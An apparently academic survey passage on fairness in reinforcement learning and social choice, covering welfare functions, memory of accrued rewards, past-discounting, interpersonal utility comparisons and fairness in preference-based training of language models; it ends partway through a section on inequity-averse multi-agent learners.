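For fixed returns, the product, the geometric mean and the sum of logarithms always give the same ranking, but they can disagree once the decision-maker averages scores over runs. For example, one option gives (8, 8) for certain, and another is a gamble that gives (20, 5) with probability 0.7 and (40, 0) with probability 0.3. The gamble has a higher expected product (70 against 64) but a lower expected geometric mean (7 against 8). Its expected sum of logarithms is minus infinity, because B might get nothing. For the same reason, the expected sum of logarithms is also minus infinity for a coin toss at every step, so this measure ranks it no higher than a single toss.

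Scoring each run by a sum of logarithms can also miss inequality within runs, which scoring each run was supposed to capture. Suppose two agents each have an even chance of 10 or 2. If their luck coincides, every run ends at (10, 10) or (2, 2). If it is opposite, every run ends at (10, 2) or (2, 10). The expected sum of logarithms is the same in both cases because it depends only on each agent's own chances. The same is true of the whole alpha-fair family in its usual form as a sum. The expected geometric mean, however, is 6 when luck coincides and about 4.5 when it is opposite. A decision-maker who wants equality within each run therefore needs a formula in which the effect of one agent's return depends on the others' returns, such as the geometric mean, the minimum or generalized Gini welfare.

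### Harsanyi's theorem and Diamond's coin

Economists argued over the same choice decades earlier. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi (1955) assumed that individuals and society both choose between gambles by maximising expected utility, and that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is. He proved that society's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities.

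If each agent judges a gamble by its expected return, any other welfare function must violate one of these assumptions. Expected welfare violates the second. A and B each expect the same return from the single coin toss as from five steps each, so both are indifferent, yet expected welfare is 0 for the toss and 10 for five steps each. Expected welfare can also override a unanimous preference. In an example from Fan and colleagues, the expected geometric mean is higher for a guaranteed (0.01, 0.01) than for the coin toss, although each user expects fifty times as much from the toss.

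The welfare of expected returns never overrides the agents in this way, because it rises whenever every agent's expected return rises, but it does break Harsanyi's first assumption. Diamond (1967), in a comment on Harsanyi's paper, defended breaking it. Suppose society can either give a benefit to A for certain or toss a coin to decide whether A or B gets it, and considers the two outcomes, (1, 0) and (0, 1), equally good. If society maximises an expected utility, it must be indifferent between these options. Diamond preferred the toss because it gives B "a fair shake", and he concluded that society may care about how it reaches an outcome as well as about the outcome.

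Max-min fairness applied to expected returns supports Diamond's view, since the lower expected return is 0.5 with the toss and 0 without it. Applied to each run, it doesn't distinguish the two cases, because the lower return is always 0. Diamond's objection therefore applies to expected welfare as well as to the plain sum. For the shared machine, the expected geometric mean is 0 with a single coin toss, the same as for always serving A, even though the toss gives B a chance.

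Harsanyi (1975) replied in *Nonlinear Social Welfare Functions* that society should meet the same standards of rationality under risk as an individual. Diamond's view faces a difficulty that supports Harsanyi. After the coin has favoured A, B can point out that a new toss would again be fairer than simply giving A the benefit. The decision-maker has to refuse, which is the same commitment problem that arises in planning for max-min fairness.

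*Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems* (Myerson, 1981) studies this dependence on timing. A decision-maker can choose a plan before chance determines which options are available, or wait and choose afterwards. In the earlier example with states L and R, max-min fairness gave both agents 2 if the decision-maker planned in advance and 0.8 if it waited. Myerson showed that an efficient rule for choosing among expected utilities avoids this effect only if it maximises a weighted sum of those utilities. Expected welfare also avoids it, but only because it uses the returns of individual runs, which can't be worked out from the agents' expected utilities.

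A decision-maker who finds both sides persuasive could average the two scores. The average is 10 for five steps each, about 9.7 for a toss at every step, 5 for a single toss and 0 for always serving A. This ranking is plausible, but someone must choose the weights, and the commitment problem arises again if the welfare of expected returns gets any weight.

### What scoring each run requires

A policy that aims for fairness in each run may need to remember what has happened. Fan and colleagues show this in an example with n users. Chance first gives one user a reward of 1. The decision-maker then chooses one user to leave out and gives 1 to each of the others. If it remembers who received the first reward, it can leave that user out, and everyone ends with 1. Without memory, it picks the right user one time in n. With ten users, expected Nash welfare is 1 with memory and 0.1 without it.

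Memory appears useless here when we measure the welfare of expected returns. If the decision-maker leaves out a user at random, each of the ten users expects 0.1 from the first step and 0.9 from the second. Each user's expected return is therefore 1, the same as with memory. But without memory, nine out of ten runs leave one user with 2 and another with nothing.

Finding the best policy is also much harder computationally when each run is scored. Fan and colleagues prove this by turning the problem of dividing indivisible goods into a decision process. Each state is an item, each action gives the item to one user, and the process moves through the items in order, so a policy that maximises Nash welfare would solve the division problem. Getting within a certain constant factor of the best division is NP-hard, so getting that close to the best policy is also NP-hard, even in a deterministic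 environment.

Suppose five items are worth 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2 to each of two users. Giving each item to whoever has less so far leads to totals of 7 and 5. The best division gives one user both 3s and the other all three 2s, so each gets 6, but finding such divisions becomes difficult with many items and users. Tossing a coin for each item is enough to maximize the welfare of expected returns, since each user then expects 6. Lotteries make indivisible items divisible on average, which is why the convex program described earlier can find the best policy in polynomial time.

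The usual way to supply the memory is to add each agent's accrued reward, its total so far, to the state. With ten agents taking turns over 100 steps, there are about four trillion possible lists of totals, too many for a table with a row for each. Fan and colleagues' algorithm, Welfare Q-Learning, avoids such a table by storing an estimate of every agent's future return for each ordinary state and action. When it acts, it adds these estimates to the accrued rewards and picks the action whose combined totals give the highest welfare.

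The method is a heuristic because its stored estimates assume that later choices will ignore the accrued rewards. Fan and colleagues don't claim that it finds the best policy, but they do claim that the estimates converge. Their proof of convergence has a gap because it requires that a small change in the table never causes a larger change in the estimates carried back from the next state. Two actions with future returns of (10, 1) and (1, 10) have equal Nash welfare, so a change of 0.01 in one entry can switch the choice and alter the estimates by about 9.

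The experiments are more encouraging. In a simulated taxi service with several routes, Welfare Q-Learning reached a higher average Nash welfare than either the same estimates used without memory or the best fixed weights on the routes. A simple alternative that served one route for 227 steps before switching to the next came close. This alternative did less well in a second simulation, where resources appeared at random and serving one goal at a time meant passing by others nearby.

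### Does fairness on average need memory?

In their 2026 paper on inference-time alignment, Siddique and colleagues reject the approach of Fan and colleagues, arguing that expected welfare can't guarantee fairness because the welfare function is nonlinear. They say the right target is the welfare of expected returns. They give no further argument, and nonlinearity alone doesn't favour their target, since both targets use the same nonlinear function. Respect for the agents' unanimous preferences would have been a better reason.

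They then state that the best policy generally depends on the rewards so far. In their example, a decision-maker can add 1 to either of two agents' totals. Generalized Gini welfare is higher when the extra unit goes to the agent with the lower total, which is the second agent if the totals are (10, 2) and the first if they are (2, 10).

This is correct for expected welfare but not for the welfare of expected returns, the target they chose. Suppose the two histories are equally likely. A policy with memory always helps the agent who is behind, so every run ends at (10, 3) or (3, 10), and the expected returns are (6.5, 6.5). A policy without memory that tosses a coin to decide whom to help adds half a unit to each agent's expected return of 6, so the expected returns are again (6.5, 6.5). With Gini weights of 2/3 and 1/3, expected welfare is about 5.33 with memory and 5.17 without it, but the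 welfare of expected returns is 6.5 in both cases.

Siddique and colleagues proved in 2020 that memory can't help in any case with discounted returns, so the tie isn't specific to this example. The same is true for a fixed number of steps if the policy may also depend on the step number.

The main theorem of the 2026 paper conflates expected welfare with the welfare of expected returns. The paper adds accrued rewards to the state and makes the reward at each step equal to the rise in welfare, F(R + r) − F(R), where R is the list of totals so far and r is the list of new rewards. Over a run, these rises add up to the final welfare minus the initial welfare, so an ordinary algorithm that maximises their expected sum maximises expected welfare. Siddique and colleagues describe this as equivalent to maximising the welfare of expected returns, which is true only in special cases, such as when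 every run ends with the same returns.

Siddique, Li and Cao similarly claim in a proposition that policies that adapt to accrued rewards achieve higher welfare than those that don't, but they prove only that welfare is at least as high. Under the welfare of expected returns, the two kinds of policy score the same. In their example, the agents have accrued (10, 0), and the options are (0, 10) and (5, 5). A decision-maker who looks only at future rewards picks (5, 5), while one who includes the past picks (0, 10) and equalises the totals. But if that state always follows a reward of (10, 0), a policy planned from the start will choose (0, 10) there without any memory of past rewards. The example therefore shows that planning afresh in the middle of a run is a mistake.

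Remembering accrued rewards can still help an algorithm that doesn't plan from the start. In the paper's experiments, the version that used accrued rewards generally achieved higher welfare than the one that didn't. Both versions use an adapted form of Bellman's recursion, which can give wrong results when the welfare function is nonlinear, and using accrued rewards may correct part of the error.

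### Adjusting a policy after training

The method in the inference-time paper is useful whichever target one prefers. It leaves an existing policy unchanged and multiplies the probability of each action by exp(λQ), where Q estimates how much the action will raise welfare and λ sets the strength of the adjustment. It then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. A small network called QFair learns the estimates from runs of the existing policy with some random actions mixed in.

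Suppose a policy serves A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, and the welfare estimates are −1 for A and +1 for B. At λ = 1, B's probability rises to about 45%, and at λ = 2 to about 86%. If B's original probability were zero, no value of λ would change it, so this method might be unable to repair a policy trained to maximise total output at the shared machine.

Siddique and colleagues tested the method in three simulations. In a simulation of sea otters and the abalones they eat, the adjusted policies kept the two populations more balanced than policies trained for fairness from the beginning. The results were much weaker in a simulation with four crops, where the adjustment increased the total harvest but did almost nothing for the worst-off crop. PPO alone collected about 700 units, nearly all from one crop, and 0.01 from the crop it harvested least. The adjustment raised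 the total to 804 and the smallest crop's harvest to 0.03. A version trained for fairness collected 483 in total but at least 52 of each crop on average.

### Fairness while the process is running

Even if every run ends with equal totals, one agent may have waited much longer than another. *Remembering to Be Fair*, by Alamdari and colleagues, compares two ways of sending 80,000 vaccine doses to two countries over four months. The first plan sends 20,000 a month to country A for two months and then the same to country B, and the second sends 10,000 a month to each. Both countries end with 40,000 doses under either plan, but under the first, B has none for two months, when people may be falling ill.

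Alamdari and colleagues propose assessing fairness at different times. Long-term fairness is assessed only at the end, periodic fairness at regular intervals, anytime fairness at every step, and bounded fairness whenever some condition holds, such as the delivery of another million doses. If we take the lower of the two countries' totals at each of the four month-ends and add these up, the first plan scores 0 + 0 + 20,000 + 40,000 = 60,000 and the second scores 100,000. To score a policy that involves chance, they average the scores of its runs, so they use expected welfare.

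The order of aggregation matters here as well. Suppose monthly shipments of 20,000 go to A, B, B and A. A is ahead by 20,000 after one month, level with B after two, behind by 20,000 after three, and level again after four. If the decision-maker measures the gap at each month-end and then adds the gaps up, the total is 40,000. If it first adds up each country's leads and deficits, they cancel, and the schedule counts as perfectly fair. Alamdari and colleagues allow both methods. The second suits cases where a later advantage makes up for an earlier disadvantage, which is doubtful for vaccines during an epidemic.

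These definitions usually require memory, and Alamdari and colleagues prove exactly when a finite memory is enough. The measure of how well each party is doing must take only finitely many values, and a finite-state machine must be able to compute its current value from the history. A measure based on who received the last doughnut meets these conditions, but one that counts how many doughnuts each person has received does not if the process can go on forever.

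Their algorithm, FairQCM, relies on the memory having no effect on the environment. If a shop gives customer C a doughnut when the counts are (3, 1, 2), the learner can work out what the same action would have done to the counts (0, 5, 1). It can therefore learn from many imagined memories after each real step. In a simulated shop with five customers, who were not always at the counter, FairQCM achieved higher Nash welfare than learners that used only their real experience.

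### Letting old advantages fade

Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, look for a compromise between ignoring the past and remembering all of it. Their first example shows why ignoring it fails. At each step, Alice and Bob split a cake and a doughnut, one item each. Alice values the cake at 0.2 and the doughnut at 0.5, and Bob values them at 0.3 and 0.5. Max-min fairness applied to each step always gives Alice the doughnut, because the worse-off person then gets 0.3 instead of 0.2. After 100 steps, Alice's total is 50 and Bob's is 30. If Alice got the doughnut only 60% of the time, both totals would be 38.

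In their second example, Alice is alone for ten steps and Bob then joins. If the decision-maker remembers everything, Bob may receive all the resources until he catches up. Kumar and Yeoh think this could be unfair to Alice, who took nothing from Bob while he was absent. They propose to discount the past as well as the future. Each agent's remembered total is

Zₜ = γₚ · Zₜ₋₁ + uₜ,

where uₜ is the agent's reward at step t and γₚ is a number between 0 and 1. At 0, only the current step counts, and at 1, the memory is perfect.

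Suppose one unit is available at each step and the decision-maker maximises the lower of the two remembered totals. With perfect memory, Bob receives the first ten units after he joins. At γₚ = 0.9, Alice's ten units count as about 6.5 when Bob arrives and continue to fade, so Bob receives five units in a row before Alice gets another. At γₚ = 0.5, he receives only one. The decision-maker could also do without discounting in this example by counting all the units given out from the moment both agents are present and dividing them equally.

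The other argument for discounting is practical, because it bounds the memory. If rewards are at most 1 per step, a perfect memory can reach 10,000 after 10,000 steps, while a discounted memory never exceeds 1/(1 − γₚ), which is 100 at γₚ = 0.99. Kumar and Yeoh infer that the number of cells needed for a grid of fixed precision doesn't depend on the length of the process. Remembering each agent's average reward instead of its total keeps the numbers small, but updating an exact average requires a count of the steps, which grows without limit.

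A bounded memory can still be large. With a grid spacing of 1 and ten agents, γₚ = 0.99 allows 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, combinations. The discounted total also fails the exact test of Alamdari and colleagues, because it can take infinitely many values between 0 and 100. If every reward is 0 or 1, a perfect memory has only t + 1 possible values after t steps, while a discounted one can have up to 2ᵗ, so the advantage of discounting depends on rounding.

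In the experiment, PPO learned to allocate two items per step among ten agents, two of whom always valued the items highly. The perfect-memory version worked well in episodes of up to 500 steps, but at 10,000 steps it was no fairer than a version without memory, while the discounted versions continued to learn. For Nash welfare, a γₚ of 0.9 was enough, which halves a reward's weight in about seven steps. Max-min fairness needed 0.99, which takes about 69 steps to do so, because the learner gets feedback on fairness only when the lowest total changes.

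It is less clear why the network failed. Perfect memory gave it ever larger input numbers, which can disrupt learning even if the information in them is useful. Alamdari and colleagues tested one learner that stores only how far each agent's total is above the lowest. A comparison with that version would have helped show whether the network failed because it remembered too much or because the numbers were too large.

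Kumar and Yeoh also cite research showing that people discount distant events and forgive old wrongs more easily. That may explain why discounting the past seems acceptable, but it doesn't make it fair. At γₚ = 0.9, Alice keeps a lead of about five units indefinitely, and someone still hurt by an early disadvantage has little reason to accept that it no longer counts.

### Whole lives or moments

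Philosophers have debated whether equality should apply to people's lives as a whole or to how they fare at particular times. McKerlie (1989), in *Equality and Time*, describes a society where people in high and low positions regularly change places. Everyone's life is equally good overall, but at any given time some live far better than others. McKerlie argues that this inequality can matter in its own right. Comparing agents by their value functions can't detect it, because each value adds up an agent's rewards over the whole run.

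Temkin's *Inequality* (1993) distinguishes three ways to compare lives over time. One can compare complete lives, simultaneous segments (such as how two people fare this year), or corresponding segments (such as one person's childhood with another's). Max-min fairness over returns compares complete runs, while the stepwise constraints of Deng and colleagues compare what happens at the same time.

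To compare agents over simultaneous segments, we must choose how long the segments are. At the shared machine, only one agent can earn anything in a single step, so the lower reward is 0 whatever the decision-maker does. Over two steps, taking turns gives A 4 and B 1. Shorter segments protect agents from long waits, but they prevent the decision-maker from making up for earlier treatment. When Bob joins after Alice has spent ten steps alone, a rule that compares simultaneous segments divides the resources equally from then on, so Alice keeps her whole lead.

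Comparing corresponding segments of the agents' lives gives a stranger result. Suppose again that one unit is available per step, and compare each agent's first ten steps, then each agent's second ten, and so on. Alice received ten units in her first ten steps, so Bob must receive ten in his, which leaves Alice nothing in her second ten. Bob must then receive nothing in his second ten, so Alice gets all ten units again. The agents keep changing places for as long as the process lasts, much like the people in McKerlie's society. No value of γₚ reproduces this rule, because past discounting weights a reward by how long ago it came, not by the stage of the agent's life.

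## Comparing one agent's return with another's

When we compare A's numbers with B's, over whole runs or at single moments, we assume they are on the same scale. They are if the machine makes parts and the rewards count parts. But if the rewards represent how much each agent benefits, a 4 for A and a 1 for B may be on different scales, and the fair division can then depend on an arbitrary choice of units.

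### The unit and the zero

An agent's choices between gambles can show how much one gain in return matters to it relative to another. If A is indifferent between a certain return of 20 and a coin toss for 40 or 0, then going from 0 to 20 matters as much to A as going from 20 to 40. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, uses gambles of this kind to give differences in one person's utility a clear meaning. But A would make the same choices if we multiplied all its returns by ten or added 10 to each. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, point out that a system that infers rewards from behaviour therefore can't tell the original returns from the altered ones. *Two Platitudes about Interpersonal Comparisons* likewise argues that choices alone can't show how strong one person's preference is compared with another's.

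The table shows how many of the ten steps at the shared machine go to A if a designer multiplies B's rewards by ten, or instead adds a guaranteed 10 to B's earnings.

| Welfare function | Original rewards | B's rewards times 10 | B's return plus 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Alpha-fairness, α = ½ | 8 | 2.9 | 10 |
| Proportional fairness (Nash welfare) | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Alpha-fairness, α = 2 | 3.3 | 6.1 | 6.7 |
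| Max-min | 2 | 7.1 | 4 |

If B's rewards are multiplied by ten, maximizing the sum of returns gives the machine to B instead of A. Max-min instead raises A's share of the time from 1/5 to 5/7, because B now needs less time to match A's return. Only Nash welfare, the product of the returns, keeps A's share at 1/2, because multiplying every product by ten doesn't change which is largest.

The guaranteed 10 raises every policy's total equally, so it doesn't change which policy has the highest sum. But the product of the returns becomes 4x(20 − x), where x is the number of steps for which A has the machine, and this increases up to x = 10. Maximizing Nash welfare therefore means giving A the machine all the time, with returns of 40 for A and 10 for B.

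According to *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, a practical advantage of Nash welfare is that designers don't need to tune the relative scales of different users' rewards. They do need to be careful about constants added to those rewards. A fixed bonus at every step is harmless in an ordinary problem of fixed length, but under Nash welfare it can determine who gets the machine.

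Nash's bargaining theory avoids this problem by multiplying each agent's gain over the disagreement point, which is what that agent would get without a deal. If B would receive the 10 even without a deal, its gain is only 10 − x, and the solution is again five steps each, with returns of (20, 15). Multiplying raw returns amounts to assuming that both agents would get 0 without a deal.

### Can anyone make the comparison?

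Economists once used comparisons between people to justify redistribution. They argued that an extra pound is worth less to someone the more they have, so moving a pound from rich to poor should raise total satisfaction. Robbins (1932), in the *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, objected that the premise is about one person's successive pounds, while the conclusion compares two people. We can settle a disagreement about what A prefers by asking A or watching what A does, but no test can settle whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than B gets from £2,000.

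Robbins imagined someone from another civilisation who claims that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of an inferior one. We might find the claim hateful, but we couldn't refute it. If B made a similar claim about using the machine, a decision-maker who believed it and maximised the sum would give B every step.

Robbins accepted that people make such comparisons all the time, but considered them conventions or value judgements, not science. In a 1938 comment, reprinted in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1997), he called the practical implications of the dispute very slender, but they are larger for a designer who has to enter actual numbers.

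Harsanyi replied that people's utilities differ because of things such as their genes, education and experience. If we knew the psychological laws behind these differences, we could work out anyone's utility from their situation and characteristics. We know these laws poorly and will make mistakes, especially about people from other cultures, but a mistaken judgement can still be meaningful. Harsanyi conceded that we may be unable to judge some cases, such as how much admirers of an obscure art form really enjoy it.

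This reply works only if the laws explain satisfaction itself. Laws that only predict choices would fit those choices just as well if we multiplied the utility of everyone with B's characteristics by ten.

Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, observed that the debate had considered only two extremes, full comparability and none. *The Possibility of Social Choice* (Sen, 1999) gives an example of partial comparability. We can be confident that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost, even if we can't match everyone's utilities exactly.

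Rough comparisons may also be enough in the machine example. Suppose we know only that one unit for B is worth between two and three units for A. In A's units, a step is then worth 4 to A and at most 3 to B, so maximizing the sum gives A every step. Max-min needs a more precise comparison, since A's time could be anywhere from 3.3 to 4.3 steps. If B's unit could be worth anywhere from two to five of A's, we couldn't tell which allocation maximizes the sum either, because a step might be worth more to A or to B.

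### What each welfare function needs

Comparing levels means judging whether A is better off than B, while comparing units means judging whether A gains more from a change than B does. Deciding which friend would most enjoy a spare concert ticket, Harsanyi's example, requires only comparing units.

| Welfare function | Changes that leave its ranking the same | What must be comparable |
|---|---|---|
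| Sum | one multiplier for everyone, plus a separate constant for each agent | units |
| Max-min | any increasing transformation, if it is the same for everyone | levels |
| Generalized Gini welfare | one multiplier and one constant for everyone | levels and units |
| Alpha-fairness, α above 0 except 1 | one multiplier for everyone | levels and units, with a meaningful zero |
| Proportional fairness | a separate multiplier for each agent | neither, but each agent needs a meaningful zero |

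The max-min row applies only when returns are certain. Harsanyi shows that if differences between one person's own levels of well-being are meaningful, comparing levels across people makes their units comparable too. If A at 20 is as well off as B at 5, and A at 40 is as well off as B at 10, then 20 of A's units equal 5 of B's. Expected returns already rely on differences within each agent's returns, so max-min over value functions also assumes comparable units.

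Roberts (2006) explains in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* how these requirements limit the choice of welfare function. Arrow had proved that if we know only how each person ranks the options, no rule for ranking them collectively can meet four conditions at once: working for all possible individual rankings, comparing two options using only information about those two, respecting unanimous preferences and having no dictator. Sen showed that this remains true even if we know how strong each person's preferences are, if we can't compare preferences between people.

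Nash's bargaining solution does not require comparing one agent's return with another's, but it violates the second condition. The choice between (32, 2) and (20, 5) depends on a third outcome, the one that follows if the agents fail to agree.

If only the units of agents' returns are comparable and the rule must treat all agents alike, the sum is the only rule that meets the conditions. If only the levels are comparable and the worse-off must count at least as much as the better-off, max-min is the only one. Choosing between the sum and max-min may therefore mean taking a position on what we can measure as well as on what is fair.

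Some welfare functions require more than comparable levels and units. Roberts shows that if only levels and units can be compared, a welfare function that ranks (10, 10) equal to (8, 14) must also rank (9, 12) and (6, 18) equal to them. Gini weights of 2/3 and 1/3 give this result. Nash welfare ranks (5, 20) equal to (10, 10) but ranks the halfway point, (7.5, 15), above both. A welfare function can penalize inequality more strongly as it grows, as Nash welfare does here, only if zero has a meaning.

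### Putting everyone on a scale from 0 to 1

Normalising replaces each agent's return V with

(V − lowest) / (highest − lowest),

where the lowest and highest are that agent's returns under its worst and best policies. Multipliers and constants then cancel. At the machine, A scores x/10 and B scores (10 − x)/10, so max-min and Nash welfare both give each agent five steps. The sum is 1 for every division and can't choose between them.

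Scaling each agent's return from 0 at its worst to 1 at its best treats the gap between worst and best as equally important for everyone. Agent A's outcomes could range from death to survival, and agent B's from a less preferred brand of tea to a preferred one, and both gaps would count the same.

Normalising also makes the division depend on options that nobody would use. Suppose the machine has a setting that lowers B's return by 1 per step and helps no one. B's lowest possible return falls from 0 to −10, so its score when A gets x steps and the setting is unused becomes (20 − x)/20. Max-min then gives A 6.7 steps instead of five, and Nash welfare gives A all ten, so B loses time at the machine because of a setting that is never used.

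### Gains over a baseline

The decision-maker can instead measure each agent's gain over some reference point, as Nash did. In *Be Considerate*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) train a learner that pursues its own goal but also gets credit for the returns others can expect afterwards. In one version, the credit for each possible value function is capped at that function's value in the initial state, so the learner loses reward if it leaves others worse off than they were at the start but gains nothing extra for making them better off.

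The baseline can matter more than the welfare function. Suppose that before the decision-maker arrived, A used the machine for six steps out of ten and it stood idle for the other four, giving returns of (24, 0). If x is the number of steps A gets, Nash welfare on the gains maximises (4x − 24)(10 − x), so A gets eight steps and the returns are (32, 2). If A had kept B out by force, A would benefit from having done so. The initial-state baseline in *Be Considerate* has the same weakness, because it protects someone who starts with little only at that low level.

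### Ranking policies instead of adding returns

In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia measure the share of all feasible policies that an agent likes no better than the chosen one, so agents' returns don't need a common scale. They measure this share by volume in the set of valid occupancy measures, which makes it the probability that the agent likes the chosen policy at least as much as one drawn uniformly at random from that set.

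Their rule picks the policy that maximizes the lowest of these shares. To test a target such as 60%, the algorithm estimates the return each agent needs to reach it, then uses a linear program to check whether one policy can give every agent that return. It raises or lowers the target until it finds the highest feasible one. Some policy always gives every agent a share of at least 1/e, or about 37%, and no higher guarantee is possible for problems of every size.

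If the decision-maker uses the same probabilities at every step of the machine, A's share is x/10 and B's is (10 − x)/10. The rule gives each agent five steps, and neither the multiplication nor the guaranteed 10 changes this. Adding the shares instead, as in the Borda count voting method, makes every division of the steps tie.

Alamdari and colleagues tested their rules on simulated inspections of five warehouses, with an inspector who could visit only one at a time. Each agent cared about certain warehouses, and the researchers multiplied each agent's penalties for incidents by a random number. With one agent per warehouse, the Gini index of the normalised returns (0 means perfect equality) was 0.44 under the sum, 0.29 under max-min and 0.02 under the new rule.

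The comparison favours the new rule. The random multipliers were morally irrelevant, and the researchers removed them by normalising returns before measuring inequality. If a larger penalty had meant that an agent really had more to lose, ignoring the difference would have been a mistake. The researchers also didn't report testing max-min on normalised returns, which is a simpler way to remove the multipliers.

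A further objection is that the volume depends on how the designer lists the actions. Suppose the machine has two buttons that both give it to A, and the model counts them as separate actions. More of the possible policies now favour A, so a policy has to give A more time to beat half of them. A's share of the machine rises from 50% to about 71%, although the second button does nothing the first didn't already do.

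### What a return leaves out

Even comparable returns may measure the wrong thing. Sen points out that people in lasting poverty or oppression may learn to take pleasure in small achievements and want only what seems feasible. Rewards based on their satisfaction then hide their deprivation. If such contentment added 10 to B's return, it would have the same effect as the guaranteed 10 in the table. Max-min would double A's time, and Nash welfare would leave B with no time.

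Differences in need raise a similar difficulty. If B needs a return of 5 to get by, the designer can count only the part of B's return above 5. Maximizing Nash welfare then gives A 2.5 steps, and the returns to A and B are 10 and 7.5 instead of 20 and 5.

A designer can treat earlier harm in the same way. Suppose someone took 5 from B before the run began. The value function still starts B at zero, but subtracting the loss from B's return again leads to (10, 7.5). If A took the 5 and still has it, adding it to A's return reduces A's time further, to about 1.9 steps. Subtracting 5 from B's return has the same effect whether the 5 is a need or a debt, even though a debt is usually owed by someone in particular.

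What an agent deserves and what it is responsible for depend on why the returns differ. B may earn less per step because it has worse tools or because it works carelessly, and max-min gives it eight steps in either case. If B repaired the machine while A did nothing, B may deserve more time, but the repair doesn't appear in either agent's return.

Sen himself proposes comparing capabilities, meaning people's real opportunities to live in ways they have reason to value. This partly addresses the problem of responsibility. If B could have used eight steps but chose two, its return is 2, although it had the opportunity to earn 8. To apply this idea, a designer would have to model what each agent could have done as well as what it received.

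### Rewards learned from people who disagree

Developers often train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. Under the widely used Bradley-Terry model, the probability that someone prefers answer y to answer y′ is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(y′)))).

The developer finds the reward function that best fits the recorded choices, then trains the language model to earn a high reward. If groups disagree, the developer can learn one reward function per group and maximise the lowest expected reward among the groups. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia mention 2024 research on max-min and Nash welfare for such training. Also in 2024, Reuel and Ma listed fairness in training from human feedback as a gap in the field.

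The formula uses only differences in reward, so a group's choices can't determine the zero point of its reward scale. Suppose group 1 prefers brief answers to detailed ones 73% of the time, and group 2 prefers detailed answers 95% of the time. The fitted difference in reward between the two kinds of answer is about 1 for group 1 and 3 for group 2. How often the max-min policy gives a brief answer depends on which answer is assigned a reward of zero.

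| Each group's zero | Expected rewards (group 1, group 2) | Max-min choice of p |
|---|---|---|
| The answer it likes less | p, 3(1 − p) | 0.75 |
| Midway between the two | p − 0.5, 3(0.5 − p) | 0.5 |
| The answer it prefers | −(1 − p), −3p | 0.25 |

All three conventions fit the choices equally well, but which one is used determines whether group 1 gets its preferred answer three quarters of the time or one quarter of the time. Nash welfare gives p = 0.5 under the first convention. Under the other two, no policy gives both groups a positive reward, so Nash welfare doesn't apply in its usual form.

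The choices fix the unit of reward, but that unit reflects how consistently a group's members choose, not how strongly they feel. The fitted difference is large if nearly everyone in a group slightly prefers detailed answers, and small if members care deeply but disagree with each other or answer carelessly. Choosing answers by the sum of the two groups' rewards would produce only detailed answers here, because group 2 is more consistent.

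The developer could measure each group's gain relative to the model's behaviour before this training. If the original model gave brief answers 80% of the time, the two groups' gains are p − 0.8 and 3(0.8 − p). One group can gain only if the other loses, so max-min leaves p at 0.8. With more kinds of answer, both groups might gain, but the result would still depend on the original model's behaviour.

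*Policy Aggregation* also mentions maximal lotteries, which choose at random among options so that no alternative beats the lottery by majority on average. When both groups contribute equal numbers of choices, detailed answers win about 61% of comparisons, so the lottery always picks a detailed answer and group 1 never gets what it prefers.

Ranking each policy by the share of policies it beats would give p = 0.5 if there were only two possible answers. But there are usually more ways to write a detailed answer than a brief one, and each version counts as a separate action, like the second button on the machine. With ten detailed versions that both groups consider equivalent, and one brief version, the rule would produce detailed answers about 93% of the time.

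## When the affected agents also act and learn

So far, one decision-maker has chosen the policy, and the agents have mostly received the results. In a road network or a team of robots, each agent may run its own policy and learn from its own experience. Suppose A and B can each request the shared machine at every step, and a coin toss decides who gets it when both do. Each gains by always requesting it, and when both do, A's expected return is 20 and B's is 5. To reach the max-min returns of (8, 8), A would have to request the machine at only four of the ten steps. But A gains 2 on average from every further request, so the fair arrangement lasts only while A wants to keep it or is forced to.

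Even an agent that has fairness as an objective may lack the information to achieve it. A may not have access to B's return, so it can't determine which of them is ahead. If output falls, neither agent can easily determine whose action caused it, a difficulty known as the credit assignment problem. Both agents are also learning, so each is adapting to the other's changing behaviour.

### Shared rewards and unequal roles

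Giving every agent the team's total reward removes the conflict of interest, but the agents may still settle into very unequal roles. Grupen and colleagues, in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Fairness and Equivariant Policies* (2021), trained three simulated pursuers to catch an evader. Pursuers with a shared reward still caught the evader even when they moved at half its speed. Pursuers rewarded only for their own captures did much worse once they were no faster than the evader. But in the successful teams, one pursuer made most of the captures while the other two herded the evader towards it.

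Grupen and colleagues call a team of pursuers fair if knowing a pursuer's identity doesn't help predict how the captures are divided. Their method, Fair-E, gives all the pursuers the same policy, so that swapping two pursuers' positions also swaps their actions. They prove that this makes the team fair if the pursuers are identical and equally likely to start in any position. In experiments, Fair-E spread the captures evenly, but its success rate fell steeply once the pursuers' speed dropped below 90% of the evader's. A softer version, Fair-ER, only penalises pursuers for acting differently from each other. It made the team fairer while barely lowering its success rate, as long as the pursuers had at least 80% of the evader's speed. Below that, the team needed specialised roles to succeed.

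The loss comes from forbidding roles, which fairness in this sense doesn't require. Since the pursuers are identical, they could draw lots before each chase to decide who plays the capturer. Each would then have the same chance of every role, and the team could keep its best strategy. One pursuer would still make the capture in each chase, so the result would be fair on average but not in each run.

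### Early methods for separate learners

One early approach changed each agent's reward so that it dislikes inequality. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, gave agents two such feelings, which amount to envy of those who earn more and guilt towards those who earn less. With N agents, a simple version of the adjusted reward is

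rᵢ − (e/(N − 1)) Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − (g/(N − 1)) Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0),

where e is the weight on envy and g the weight on guilt.

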